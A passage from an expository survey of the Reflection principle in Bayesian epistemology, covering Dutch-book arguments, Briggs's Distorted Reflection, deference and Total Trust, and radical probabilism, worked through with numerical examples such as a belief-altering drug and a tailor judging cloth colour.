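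The beliefs of a person who violates Reflection could all be true, so van Fraassen has to explain why he still calls her incoherent. He points to Moore's paradox. "It will rain, and I don't believe that it will rain" may well be true of someone, but she can't coherently believe it of herself. In a similar example, a man proposes marriage, and the woman answers that she fully intends to marry him and that, according to statistics, 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage. Her statements may both be true, but she is talking about her decision as if it were somebody else's. Van Fraassen thinks that a person who calmly predicts that she will manage her beliefs badly makes the same mistake. He doesn't think this is always a serious failing. He says it is human to prefer sometimes not to live up to one's own standards of belief, just as people sometimes cheat on their taxes.

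The defence is most convincing for the scientist, who can do something about her diet's effects. The woman with the spiked drink can't, so in her case the defence depends on whether her later confidence is really an opinion. If LSQ didn't affect the rest of her thinking, she would warn her family, choose a calm day and argue sensibly with anyone who doubted her, and it would be hard to deny that she believed she could fly.

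The person who forgets her dinner is an even worse fit, because she is neither disabled nor careless. Van Fraassen deals with memory separately, with the example of a croissant he ate for breakfast. A year later, he says, he should have a definite opinion about how often he ate croissants at the time, but a completely vague opinion about any particular day. A completely vague opinion is compatible with every exact credence, so it doesn't conflict with his present certainty. He has suggested the same for the traveller who arrives in Shangri-La. But once there, she is in the same position as someone who knows only that the monks tossed a fair coin, and that person should surely be 0.5 confident of heads. Van Fraassen also admits, in a note, that vagueness can't save Reflection for someone who is certain now and sees a real chance of later having a definite opinion short of certainty. So his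 defence works for the traveller only if she is sure, while still on the mountain path, that she won't later settle on 0.5.

In practice, van Fraassen's defence and Jeffrey's revision lead to much the same behaviour. On either view, a person decides today which of her possible later states deserve her trust, and she ignores what the drug LSQ will make her think. Van Fraassen suggests that he and his critics may disagree only about what to call rational.

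### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt in order to keep the betting argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection. A person who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. A person who believes *that she has* these two beliefs is self-doubting. She is bound to be wrong about something, since either she doesn't have both beliefs or one of them is false. But what she believes about herself could be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

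Briggs uses a suppositional test to tell whether a losing set of bets exposes incoherence or self-doubt. The test is to take the bets the person actually accepts and work out what they would pay in other possible situations, including those in which she has different credences and would have bet differently. If the bets lose money in every situation, she is incoherent. If they lose only in situations where her credences would lead her to accept them, she is self-doubting. The person from the first section who paid $105 for two tickets worth $100 between them is incoherent by this test, because she loses money whatever happens and whatever she believes.

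If the woman in the rain example turns out not to be 0.50 confident of rain, she has made only the first two bets, the ticket and the side bet, and she loses $2. But if her credence had been 0.50 and the day had stayed dry, those two bets would have made her $18. She would also have accepted a third bet, but the test counts only the bets she actually made, so she counts as self-doubting. On Briggs's view, she suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, and there is nothing wrong with this if she has grounds for suspicion. Someone who might be force-fed LSQ has such grounds and should doubt herself.

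The commuter who plans not to conditionalize fares worse, but only given an extra assumption. If it doesn't snow, she has bought the $75 ticket and made the side bet, and she loses $4. Those bets would have made her $41 if it had snowed and the train had been late. Briggs excludes this possibility by assuming, as Lewis did, that the commuter can't be mistaken about her evidence. Once she has learned that there is no snow, only situations without snow are relevant, and if it does snow, only snowy ones are. Either way she loses $4 in every relevant situation, so she counts as incoherent.

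Anna Mahtani argues against this step in *Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose the woman in the rain example will know tomorrow whether her credence is 0.50. That knowledge is then part of her evidence, so the test must exclude the situations in which her credence is different, including the one in which she makes $18. She loses $2 in every remaining situation, so the test classifies her as incoherent.

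Mahtani thinks this is clearly the wrong result, and adapts the spaghetti case to argue against it. A woman suspects that she may forget what she had for dinner, but she won't. Briggs would call her self-doubting. Mahtani then adds that someone will later offer the woman a bet on what she ate, and that her response will reveal her own credence to her. It's hard to see how learning her own credence could make her incoherent.

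Briggs replied in correspondence that the verdict is correct, because a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani answers with the example of someone watching a game of chess. A very reliable chess master tells her that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules well enough to work out which player, but she guesses out of laziness and happens to be right. She doesn't seem incoherent, and she wouldn't seem so if she had worked through the moves quickly and was confident of her answer but not quite certain. Briggs also gives up much of the original distinction with this reply, since it implies that a person is incoherent if she merely suspects that she might fail to conditionalize.

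Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for Reflection and conditionalization either both succeed or both fail. Her objection to the suppositional test is strong, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between incoherence and self-doubt, which she relies on when she says the test puts people in the wrong group.

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani offers a different test, modelled on logic. Sentences are logically inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. Likewise, a person is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The betting argument for Reflection fails this test because "my credence in rain is 0.50" can be reinterpreted as a claim about something else, such as the price of tea, so that its truth no longer depends on whether the person makes the third bet. Mahtani leaves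 open whether the argument for conditionalization passes.

Rescorla's results also distinguish the two arguments, because only the argument for conditionalization still works when people can be wrong about their evidence and their own credences. These results support conditionalization better than Briggs's test does. But they don't explain what to say about the woman who drinks LSQ or the diner who forgets, because neither will conditionalize.

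### What an imagined case can refute

Van Fraassen complains that some of these cases are too much like cartoons. In one of Maher's examples, a man is sure that ten drinks will make him overconfident. Van Fraassen replies that nobody can be sure of this, since alcohol sometimes makes people gloomy or underconfident instead. But he presents Reflection as a condition of coherence for anyone with opinions, and a single possible exception, however rare, refutes such a principle. The betting argument isn't realistic either, as it involves people who have exact credences and accept every fair bet. Some of the cases are also ordinary, such as forgetting what one had for dinner.

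The details of a case affect what it refutes. Mahtani points out that someone who is *certain* that she will forget her dinner is also certain that she will fail to conditionalize, so Briggs ought to call her incoherent, just as van Fraassen does. This version refutes only a narrow reading of Reflection, on which anyone who knows what her later credence will be should adopt it now. It doesn't refute a wider reading, on which she should avoid the combination of knowing her later credence and having a different one today. A woman who has decided to take LSQ could satisfy the wider reading by deciding not to take it. A woman who merely suspects that someone spiked her drink can't give up the suspicion without ignoring what her friend told her, and she may well conditionalize after all, so her case counts against both readings.

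The cases are much less useful for explaining what has gone wrong. Christensen, Briggs and van Fraassen can all agree that taking the drug LSQ tomorrow is no reason to believe today that one can fly, but they give incompatible explanations. Verdicts about cases can also be mistaken, as the small-town scientist's confidence probably is.

Every case also depends on information that a real person may not have. Christensen stipulates what LSQ does, and the traveller on the mountain path knows exactly what the monks are planning. The William James University case leaves open whether the change is an education or a corruption, so we can't reach a verdict until the student decides which it is. Persi's case has a precise answer, 0.95, only because Maher specifies how likely Persi is to know how the coin landed. In that case, your later certainty is still good evidence even though Reflection fails,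 and if you discounted it completely, you would go back to a credence of 0.5.

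## How much to discount a belief that may have been altered

The cases against Reflection show that a person should sometimes discount a later opinion, but most of them don't show by how much. Briggs generalizes the calculation behind Persi's 0.95, starting from the conditions under which a person shouldn't discount her later opinion at all.

### When no discount is needed

A doctor has ordered a scan. It may show a dark spot (she gives this a credence of 0.3), a blurred edge (0.1) or nothing unusual (0.6). Either abnormality would make her 0.6 confident that her patient is ill, and a clear scan would make her 0.1 confident. Her credence today is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.30. On Briggs's account, Reflection holds for her if she is certain of two things:

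- She will conditionalize on whatever the scan shows.
- Her evidence will be true. If she becomes certain that the scan shows a dark spot, it does show one.

Suppose that tomorrow she will be 0.6 confident that the patient is ill. Since she will conditionalize, only an abnormal result, either a spot or a blurred edge, could bring her to 0.6, and since her evidence will be true, the scan will be abnormal. Today she thinks illness is 0.6 likely given a spot and 0.6 likely given a blurred edge. Her present credence in illness, given that she will be 0.6 confident tomorrow, is the weighted average of these two numbers, (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6)/0.4, which is 0.6. The same reasoning applies to any proposition A and any credence r, because her present credence in A is r given each piece of evidence that could lead her to r, so the weighted average is also r.

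Briggs calls this principle Qualified Reflection. The derivation also assumes that the doctor knows her present credences, that she will learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive results, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right way to update. Jonathan Weisberg proved a very similar result in 2007, but he assumed that the person is certain she will continue to know her own credences. Briggs's assumptions are slightly weaker, because Weisberg's implies that the person's evidence will be true.

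A drug can make either condition fail. LSQ might make someone overrate her evidence that she can fly, or convince her of something false that would be good evidence if it were true. Forgetting, as in the spaghetti case, makes the first condition fail.

Losing track of time can also cause trouble for Reflection. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. One popular answer is that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, since about a third of the wakings in a long series of such experiments would follow heads. On that answer, she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although she will learn nothing she didn't expect. Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that the difficulty comes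 more from her not knowing what day it is than from the forgetting. He points out that the same problem arises for someone who forgets nothing but can't tell whether one round of the experiment has passed or two. He concludes that the intuitions behind Reflection depend on assuming that people remember their past and know the time.

### How far a later belief is likely to overshoot

Qualified Reflection applies only to someone who is certain that she will always conditionalize on true evidence, and hardly anyone can be certain of that. But a person may have doubts about only some of the credences she could end up with. For example, a scientist who ends up 0.45 confident of a hypothesis that is hard to test may well have got there by weighing the evidence, but overconfidence is a more likely explanation if she ends up certain of it.

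Suppose the doctor will read the scan at the end of a night shift. If the scan is clear, there is a one-in-six chance that she will mistake a harmless shadow for a dark spot and become 0.6 confident that the patient is ill. She can reach 0.6 by seeing a real abnormality, which has a probability of 0.4, or by misreading a clear scan, which has a probability of 0.1. So if she ends up 0.6 confident, there is a 0.2 chance that the scan is clear and her confidence is too high by 0.5. On average, it is too high by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Her confidence now that the patient is ill, given that she will later be 0.6 confident, should therefore be 0.5.

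Briggs uses D for the average amount by which a later credence exceeds what the true evidence supports:

D = Σ [r − P0(A | W)] × P0(W | P1(A) = r).

Each W combines one possible state of the evidence with the supposition that her later credence will be r, and the sum runs over all of these combinations. The principle that Briggs calls Distorted Reflection is then

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − D.

D, the average of r − P0(A | W), equals r minus the average of P0(A | W). By the laws of probability, that last average is P0(A | P1(A) = r), so subtracting D from r gives the credence on the left-hand side. The principle follows from the axioms, so nobody with coherent credences can violate it where its terms are defined. Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes' theorem, which also breaks a number that is hard to estimate into parts that are easier.

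D is negative if she expects to be underconfident. It can be zero even when she expects large errors, as long as they cancel out. Green and Hitchcock's Rational Joe satisfies Reflection in this way. Briggs regards this as a lucky coincidence that occurs only because Joe has no idea which way he will err.

In the original LSQ case, nothing could have justified the belief in flying. Briggs also works through a version in which something could. God might descend from the clouds and announce in a booming voice that the woman can fly. She thinks there is a 0.001 chance of this, and it would rightly make her 0.99 confident. Without an announcement, her credence that she can fly is 0.001. If she takes LSQ, she will believe that the announcement happened whether or not it did. The formula for D becomes

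D = 0.989 × P(LSQ without an announcement) / [P(LSQ without an announcement) + P(announcement)].

If she thinks there is a 0.1 chance of taking LSQ, independently of any announcement, the fraction is 0.0999/0.1009, or about 0.99, and D is about 0.979. On the supposition that she will be 0.99 confident, she should now be only 0.99 − 0.979, or about 0.011, confident that she can fly. Other chances of taking LSQ give the following results:

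| Chance of taking LSQ | Credence that she can fly, supposing she will be 0.99 confident of it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.99 |

The top row equals her credence in flying before she supposes anything, so if she is certain to be drugged, her later confidence should not affect that credence. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk of being drugged halves the weight of the belief, because the only good reason for the belief is just as unlikely.

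### The chance that a belief is sound

The same calculation has a simpler form for someone who wants to separate the beliefs she would trust from the ones she wouldn't. Let s be the probability that a later belief is sound, given that her credence will be r. If the belief is sound, she defers to it and her credence is r. The law of total probability then gives

P(A | r) = s·r + (1 − s)·P(A | r, altered).

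The tailor is 0.3 confident today that her cloth is green. Tomorrow she may see it in a better light, or somebody may give her a pill that makes her more confident that it is green. She thinks that if she becomes 0.9 confident, there is a 0.8 chance that her belief is sound and a 0.2 chance that it came from the pill. If it came from the pill, the cloth would still be 0.3 likely to be green. Her credence today, on the supposition that she will be 0.9 confident, should therefore be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. In Briggs's terms, D is 0.12. The same formula gives Persi's 0.95, as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5.

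The tailor's general confidence that nobody will drug her is the wrong value for s. She might be 0.9 confident of that, and think that looking at the cloth has a 0.2 chance of leaving her 0.9 confident it is green, while the pill has a 0.45 chance of doing so. The probability that she reaches 0.9 by looking is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the probability that she reaches it through the pill is 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.045. So s is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.045), or 0.8. Given that she will hold this belief, the chance that someone drugged her doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

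The last term in the formula also depends on the case. The tailor used her present credence for it because she thought the pill had nothing to do with the cloth's colour. If a rival would give her the pill only when the cloth wasn't green, the term would be zero and her credence should be 0.72. An altered belief can also carry some information, as a tired doctor's opinion usually does, and then the term lies between the agent's present credence and r.

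Neither Briggs's formula nor the mixture provides a value for s. Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, and the mixture also requires deferring to sound beliefs, so a coherent person can satisfy both while trusting almost anything. Someone who dismisses every unwelcome opinion as the effect of a drug has set s close to zero for those opinions, and her credences may still be coherent. To criticize her, we need an account of which physical processes count as sound reasoning.

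The formulas also don't protect her against an alteration she hasn't thought of. If a neurosurgeon will secretly rearrange her beliefs tonight and she gives this no credence, she will apply no discount for it. Zollman and Dorst don't count her as incoherent if a bookmaker profits from such tampering, since she couldn't have foreseen the loss.

### Why surprising beliefs deserve more suspicion

Economists have studied a similar problem about information from other people. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes an agent who hears how a source is supposed to work but isn't sure that it works that way. She assigns probability τ to the official account and 1 − τ to an alternative. When a message arrives, she applies Bayes' rule to the mixture of the two, so her new credence is a weighted average of the one she would have if she trusted the source and the one she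 would have if she didn't. The tailor's calculation has the same structure.

The message itself changes the weights. If p is the probability of the message according to the official account and q is its probability according to the alternative, her trust after receiving it is

τp / [τp + (1 − τ)q].

Her trust falls whenever the message was less likely if the official account is true than if the alternative is. In Noor and Yang's example, a text asking for money makes you worry about the sender if it seems to come from a family member, but makes you suspect a scam if it seems to come from an acquaintance.

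Suppose that a family member would ask for money with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.1 if not. An acquaintance would do so with probabilities 0.005 and 0.001, and a scammer always asks. Before the text arrives, you think there is a 0.2 chance that the person is in need and a 0.99 chance that a text in their name would be genuine. If you trusted the text completely, your credence that the person was in need would rise to about 0.56 in both cases, because each person is five times as likely to ask when in need. Once you allow for scams, your trust in the family member's text is still about 0.95, and your credence that they are in need is about 0.54. Your trust in the acquaintance's text drops to 0.15, and your credence that they are in need is about 0.25.

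Standard Bayesian updating on a fully trusted source is homogeneous, meaning that only the ratios between a message's probabilities matter, not how rare the message is overall. Noor and Yang prove that if an agent's choices satisfy all their conditions for Bayesian updating other than homogeneity, she behaves as if she were applying Bayes' rule to a mixture of the official source and a fixed alternative. If there is also a source she treats as completely uninformative, her choices determine a single value of τ. They report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the source they had been told about.

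So we may be able to measure how much someone trusts a source by observing how she reacts to it. That measurement doesn't settle how much she *should* trust the source, and the method works only if τ and the alternative stay the same across situations. Noor and Yang also assume that their agent makes no mistakes in her own reasoning. The tailor can follow that agent's approach today by treating tomorrow's credence as a message from a possibly unreliable source, but by tomorrow the pill may have affected the reasoning she needs for the calculation.

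### Looking back after a change for the worse

In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) considers what a person should do once her beliefs have changed for the worse. He reverses the direction of Reflection. Her present credence in A, on the supposition that her earlier credence in A was r, should be r. If the diner weeks later finds a note recording that she was certain she was eating spaghetti, she should become certain of it again. Spohn thinks this principle underlies our efforts to fight forgetting, such as writing things down and building archives.

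His full principle combines the forward and backward principles. Whichever state of opinion a person considers superior, the earlier or the later, should determine her credences. The woman who expects to take LSQ considers her later state inferior, so even on the supposition that she will be 0.99 confident she can fly, she should keep her present credence. The forward and backward principles can both apply to the same two states only if the person's credences are the same in each, since otherwise each state's credences would have to be replaced by the other's.

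The backward principle also applies to someone who has no note to consult. Suppose she has forgotten whether her dental appointment is on Tuesday or Wednesday. She thinks there is a 0.7 probability that yesterday she was sure it was Tuesday, and a 0.3 probability that she was sure it was Wednesday. Her credence in Tuesday should then be 0.7. She can't coherently guess Wednesday while thinking that she was probably sure of Tuesday before she forgot. Spohn limits the principle to beliefs about the outside world, because a forgetful person is still a better authority on her present state of mind than her earlier self was.

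Spohn lets the person judge which of her states is superior. He admits that people can disagree about gut feelings and epiphanies, but treats that dispute as separate from the principle. Because she is the judge, the principle is least useful when an alteration also affects her judgment of superiority. Someone who has taken LSQ may regard her belief that she can fly as a discovery, and the principle then supports keeping it.

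Spohn also holds that every change of opinion is either favourable or unfavourable, because truth is the only standard for opinions. Some changes seem to be both, as when someone learns that she will meet the president on Friday and simultaneously forgets that she has promised to see the vice-president then. He proposes to treat this as two changes, one good and one bad, but he has no general rule for what to believe after a bad change followed by a good one.

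Suppose a juror's credence that a witness lied is 0.2 on Monday, and a drug raises it to 0.6 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she reads a phone record that is four times as likely if the witness lied as if he didn't, and she updates correctly on it. Her odds that he lied rise from 3:2 to 6:1, a credence of about 0.86. She shouldn't trust this credence, since part of it came from the drug, but going back to 0.2 would mean ignoring the phone record. Without the drug, the record would have moved her odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a credence of 0.5. She should trust this credence, which she can find only by working out what she would have thought without the drug.

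Distorted Reflection gives 0.5 directly if the juror applies it on Monday and can infer from the 0.86 that she will have taken the drug and read the record. Spohn accepts that Briggs's correction may be right but objects that it handles both changes in one step, when we should first understand each of them. On Wednesday the juror also has a practical problem, because she must judge how strongly the drug affected her while it may still be affecting her judgment.

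### Letting a later self decide

How much weight a later opinion deserves depends on what the person will do with it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone who will conditionalize on it and then choose the best option. She can still do what she would have done without the evidence, and she will do something else only if it looks better by her present credences conditional on the evidence.

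Suppose that treating the doctor's patient is worth 10 if he is ill and −6 if he isn't, and that sending him home is worth 0. Her present credence that he is ill is 0.3, so treatment has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6, or −1.2, and without a scan she would send him home. After an abnormal scan, treatment is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6, or 3.6. After a clear scan, she would still send him home. The chance of an abnormal scan is 0.4, so waiting for the scan is worth 0.4 × 3.6, or 1.44.

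This argument fails if she may not update properly. Suppose she may be so exhausted by the time the scan arrives that she would treat the patient whatever it showed. That outcome is worth −1.2 to her now. If its probability is f, waiting is worth 1.44(1 − f) − 1.2f, which is positive only if f is below about 0.55. She can accept a large risk of exhaustion in this case because ignoring the scan would lose her less than a useful scan would gain her.

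To extend Good's reasoning to other people's opinions and her own future ones, an agent needs to know when it is worth letting those opinions guide her choices. *Reflection and disagreement* (Elga 2007) proposes that an agent who completely trusts an adviser's judgment should believe what she expects the adviser would believe if the adviser had the agent's extra evidence. This works well for forgetting. The diner should stay certain that she is eating spaghetti, because her later self would be certain of it too if she could see the plate. The proposal doesn't help with the drug LSQ, because someone who has taken it may believe she can fly however much evidence we give her.

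Elga and several others have also defended a related principle, New Reflection, for experts who are unsure of their own reliability. Suppose a friend has glimpsed a fair coin in poor light. If it landed heads, she is 0.9 confident of heads, and if it landed tails, she is 0.8 confident of tails. She doesn't know exactly how confident she is, since otherwise she could work out how the coin landed. You haven't seen the coin, but if you suppose that she is 0.9 confident of heads, you should be certain of heads, because she has that credence only if the coin landed heads. Under Reflection, you would be only 0.9 confident. Under New Reflection, you adopt the credence she would have if she learned her own credences. She would then be certain of heads, so New Reflection gives the right answer.

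*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that New Reflection isn't enough. In a modified version of the example, your friend is 0.8 confident of tails if the coin landed heads, and 0.8 confident of heads if it landed tails. If she learned her own credences, she could again work out how the coin landed, so you can satisfy New Reflection as easily as before. But if you let her place an even-money bet for you, she would lose it every time.

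The martingale property doesn't separate a reliable friend from an unreliable one either. If your friend is reliable, you expect her credence in heads to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which differs from your own 0.5. If she is always wrong, you expect it to be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches yours.

On Dorst and colleagues' definition, you defer to someone if, for any decision, you would be at least as happy to let her credences settle it as your own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. They prove that deference in this sense is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. Under Total Trust, your estimate of any quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or the payoff of a bet, should be at least t if you suppose that hers is at least t.

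An example shows how one half of the proof works. Suppose your estimate of X, given that hers is at least 10, is only 8. Someone then offers a choice between X and a fixed payment of 9.99, and you are sure that her estimate won't fall between 9.99 and 10. She will choose X if her estimate is at least 10 and take the payment otherwise. When she chooses X, you expect to get only 8, so you would rather take the payment. Whenever Total Trust fails, then, there is some decision you would rather not leave to her. The other half of the proof establishes the converse.

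Total Trust covers estimates because trusting someone about every proposition isn't enough, even if you also trust her conditional probabilities. In one counterexample, your credences in three possibilities are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert's credences depend on which possibility is true, but she would accept the bet in all three, expecting to gain 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. By your credences, the bet loses 0.26 on average. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, so it isn't only about bets.

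A bookmaker can still exploit someone who doesn't have this kind of trust in her later self. He can offer her a choice of bets before her credences change and another afterward, so that her choices guarantee a loss even though she is free not to bet each time. He can't do this if she trusts her later credences. As with the earlier betting arguments, the loss doesn't show that a woman who expects to be on LSQ should trust the beliefs she will have under its influence.

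Few people deserve trust about every decision. You might let a forecaster make a decision that depends on tomorrow's weather but not ask her whether to throw out your old bananas, and a person who expects to be on LSQ might trust her later self about everything except flying. Whether to trust a belief also depends on the stakes. After Persi says "heads", you will be certain of heads when you should be 0.95 confident. If you then bet $10 on heads at even money, you will win $9 on average. But because you are certain, you would also accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $99 on tails, which loses $4 on average.

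The same reasoning applies when the tailor can decide today or wait until tomorrow, when she may know more. Suppose that deciding today would gain her nothing, while tomorrow a sound later self would gain 10 by deciding and an altered one would lose 100. If the chance of alteration is a, waiting is worth 10(1 − a) − 100a, or 10 − 110a, on average. She should therefore wait only if a is below 1/11, or about 0.09. She estimates a at 0.1, so she would lose 1 on average by waiting and should decide today. This holds even though learning that she would be 0.9 confident tomorrow that the cloth is green should raise her credence in that from 0.3 to 0.78.

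If deciding today would gain her 4, waiting would be better only if the chance of alteration were below 6/110, or about 0.05. She could make waiting safer by limiting what her later self can do, for instance by leaving most of her money with a friend overnight. If that reduced the possible loss from 100 to 20, and deciding today would gain her nothing, waiting would be better as long as the chance of alteration was below a third.

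## Trust without an update rule: radical probabilism and logical induction

To discount a later belief, a person has to list the ways her credence might change and judge whether her evidence would support each one. A radical probabilist often can't do this. She may expect another week of thought to change her mind about a problem, without knowing how and without following any rule that turns experiences into credences. Skyrms calls this black-box learning.

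Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) compares trust without an update rule to living with a perfectly rational roommate. The roommate conditionalizes on everything he sees and hears, but you hear only his opinions on a few matters, such as whether to get a cat. These opinions change from day to day, and he can only partly explain each change. You can check whether his opinions make sense as a series, even though you can't check each update. Demski thinks Jeffrey would have described our relation to our own minds in much the same way, but without assuming that a hidden rule produces the changes.

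### Bets that need no update rule

The betting argument for conditionalization doesn't apply to this person because, like Fuchs and Schack's physicist, she doesn't know in advance how she will respond to her evidence. The betting argument for the martingale property doesn't require her to know this.

Suppose the tailor is 0.3 confident today that her cloth is green. She thinks that by tomorrow her credence will be either 0.6 or 0.2, with even chances, so she expects it to be 0.4 on average. The bookmaker makes two trades with her today:

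1. He pays her $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the cloth is green.
2. He sells her, for $40, a certificate that will pay her $1 tomorrow for every percentage point of her credence in green.

Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to her for whatever she then thinks it is worth, and uses the money to pay what he owes on the certificate. If her credence is 0.6, both amounts are $60, and if it is 0.2, both are $20. Either way he keeps the $10 difference between today's two prices. If she had expected her credence to fall, he could have profited by selling the ticket and buying the certificate. He can profit from such trades unless her credence today equals the credence she expects to have tomorrow.

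The martingale property therefore limits how likely she can think it is that her credence will move to a given value, though it could still move to any value. If she is 0.3 confident today, she can't think there is more than a one-in-three chance that she will be at least 0.9 confident tomorrow, because the average would then exceed 0.3. This partly answers the complaint that Jeffrey's rule places no limit on the new credence it takes as input. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, points out that someone can follow Jeffrey's rule and still be incoherent if the new credences she might reach don't average out to her present one.

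Skyrms derives the property from a theorem about markets. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges cost $3 today. Tomorrow oranges will cost $1, and apples will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the money and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow she can sell the apples for at least $2, which more than pays for the orange she owes. She is sure to profit, and the argument doesn't use probabilities. Such a profit is impossible exactly when today's price list is a weighted combination, with no negative weights, of the lists that might hold tomorrow.

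To apply this to beliefs, Skyrms treats credences as prices. Imagine one ticket that pays $1 if the tailor's credence in green is 0.7 tomorrow, and a second that pays $1 if her credence is 0.7 tomorrow and the cloth is green. If her credence is 0.7 tomorrow, the first ticket will be worth $1 and the second 70 cents. If it isn't, both will be worthless. The second ticket must therefore cost 0.7 times as much as the first today. The ratio of the two prices is her present credence in green on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be 0.7. She must therefore obey Reflection, and the martingale property follows.

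Skyrms makes no assumption about how she will arrive at 0.7. He does assume that all bets eventually pay out, and that tomorrow the market will know her credence, which is the kind of self-knowledge Rescorla questions.

For a single proposition, the martingale property is weaker than Reflection. Suppose the tailor's credence in green is 0.3, and a pill will set it at random to 0.7 with probability 1/3 or to 0.1 with probability 2/3, whatever colour the cloth is. Her expected future credence is also 0.3, so the martingale property holds. But even on the supposition that the pill will move her to 0.7, her credence in green should still be 0.3, which violates Reflection. A series of credences can therefore satisfy the martingale property even if it has nothing to do with the truth.

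### Why a coherent person expects to settle down

Suppose the tailor satisfies the martingale property every day forever. An investor buys a $1 ticket on green from her whenever her credence is 0.4 or lower, and sells it back when her credence reaches 0.6 or higher. He makes at least 20 cents on each swing, and the most he can lose is the 40 cents he may have paid for a ticket he still holds. Every trade is fair by her credences, so she expects him to break even on average. She therefore expects at most two swings, because with a higher average his gains would outweigh his largest possible loss.

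The same argument applies to any other pair of levels. It is the main idea behind the martingale convergence theorem, which implies that she must be certain her credence will eventually settle on some value. Skyrms concludes that coherence entails convergence. The standard theorem requires probabilities to add up over infinite lists of possibilities, a requirement he connects with allowing infinitely many bets. He reports that Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) recovers a version of the result for people who can make only finitely many bets at a time.

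These theorems describe what the person is certain will happen, and she may be wrong. The observer from the first section, who considered only two possible biases for a coin, satisfied the martingale property at every toss and was certain that her credences would settle, but they never did. The philosopher Gordon Belot has criticized Bayesians for a related kind of overconfidence. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) explains that a Bayesian who watches an endless series of coin tosses is certain that she will come to know the truth of any hypothesis about the series. Belot objects that this certainty seems to fall short of a minimum standard of modesty.

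Demski wants beliefs that settle, and he argues that conditionalization doesn't guarantee this, even for an observer who can learn any fixed bias of a coin. In his example, a coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. If the observer estimates the bias from the overall frequency, her estimate will swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. Adding hypotheses can fix the problem for this coin, but Demski doubts that anyone could list enough to cover the real world. He thinks a rational agent should notice that her credence keeps rising only to fall again, and should stop moving it so far.

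Even if beliefs do settle, that helps little with alterations, since altered beliefs can settle too. If LSQ leaves someone permanently 0.99 confident that she can fly, her confidence has settled. And if a pill disturbs her beliefs only once, they can still settle later.

### Changes that count as learning

Skyrms's derivation faces the same problem cases as van Fraassen's, such as LSQ. Jeffrey responded by applying Reflection only to changes that a person regards as reasonable, and Skyrms similarly took Reflection to mark cases of genuine learning. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) develops this restriction into an account of what betting arguments are for.

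Huttegger follows Frank Ramsey, a founder of the betting approach, in treating the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. A person who is open to a Dutch book has given different odds to bets that are equivalent by her own standards. The bets reveal this inconsistency but don't determine how she should respond to it. Ulysses violates Reflection because he expects the sirens to ruin his judgment. Huttegger thinks the betting argument correctly identifies this problem but does not require Ulysses to adopt the sirens' beliefs before he sails. Forgetting is also a fault on this view, but a person may sensibly accept a little of it if avoiding it would be too burdensome.

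Huttegger also supports the restriction with an argument based on accuracy rather than bets. The woman in the rain example thought rain 0.25 likely on the supposition that she would be 0.50 confident of it. If the inaccuracy of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, then a credence of 0.50 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whether or not it rains. On the same supposition, she expects a credence of 0.25 to have an inaccuracy of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. So if she were planning her later credences and wanted them to be accurate, she would not plan to be 0.50 confident in those circumstances. Only a plan that satisfies Reflection cannot be improved in this way. Huttegger proves this result for a broad class of inaccuracy measures.

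A juror who trusts the jury's discussions to improve her judgment can't consistently be 0.3 confident that the defendant is guilty while expecting the discussions to leave her 0.8 confident on average. Either she should be more confident of guilt already, or she shouldn't regard the discussions as a way of learning.

But the restriction doesn't settle which to give up, because she has to know whether the discussions count as learning before she can tell whether Reflection applies to them. If she uses Reflection as the test of learning, she has to ask whether she would be 0.8 confident on the supposition that she will be, which amounts to asking whether she already trusts the later credence. So the restriction presupposes trust and doesn't explain it. Huttegger doesn't claim otherwise. He says he wants to clarify which assumptions Reflection depends on, and he stresses that his arguments deal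 with future beliefs only as the person sees them now.

### The sequence a person trusts

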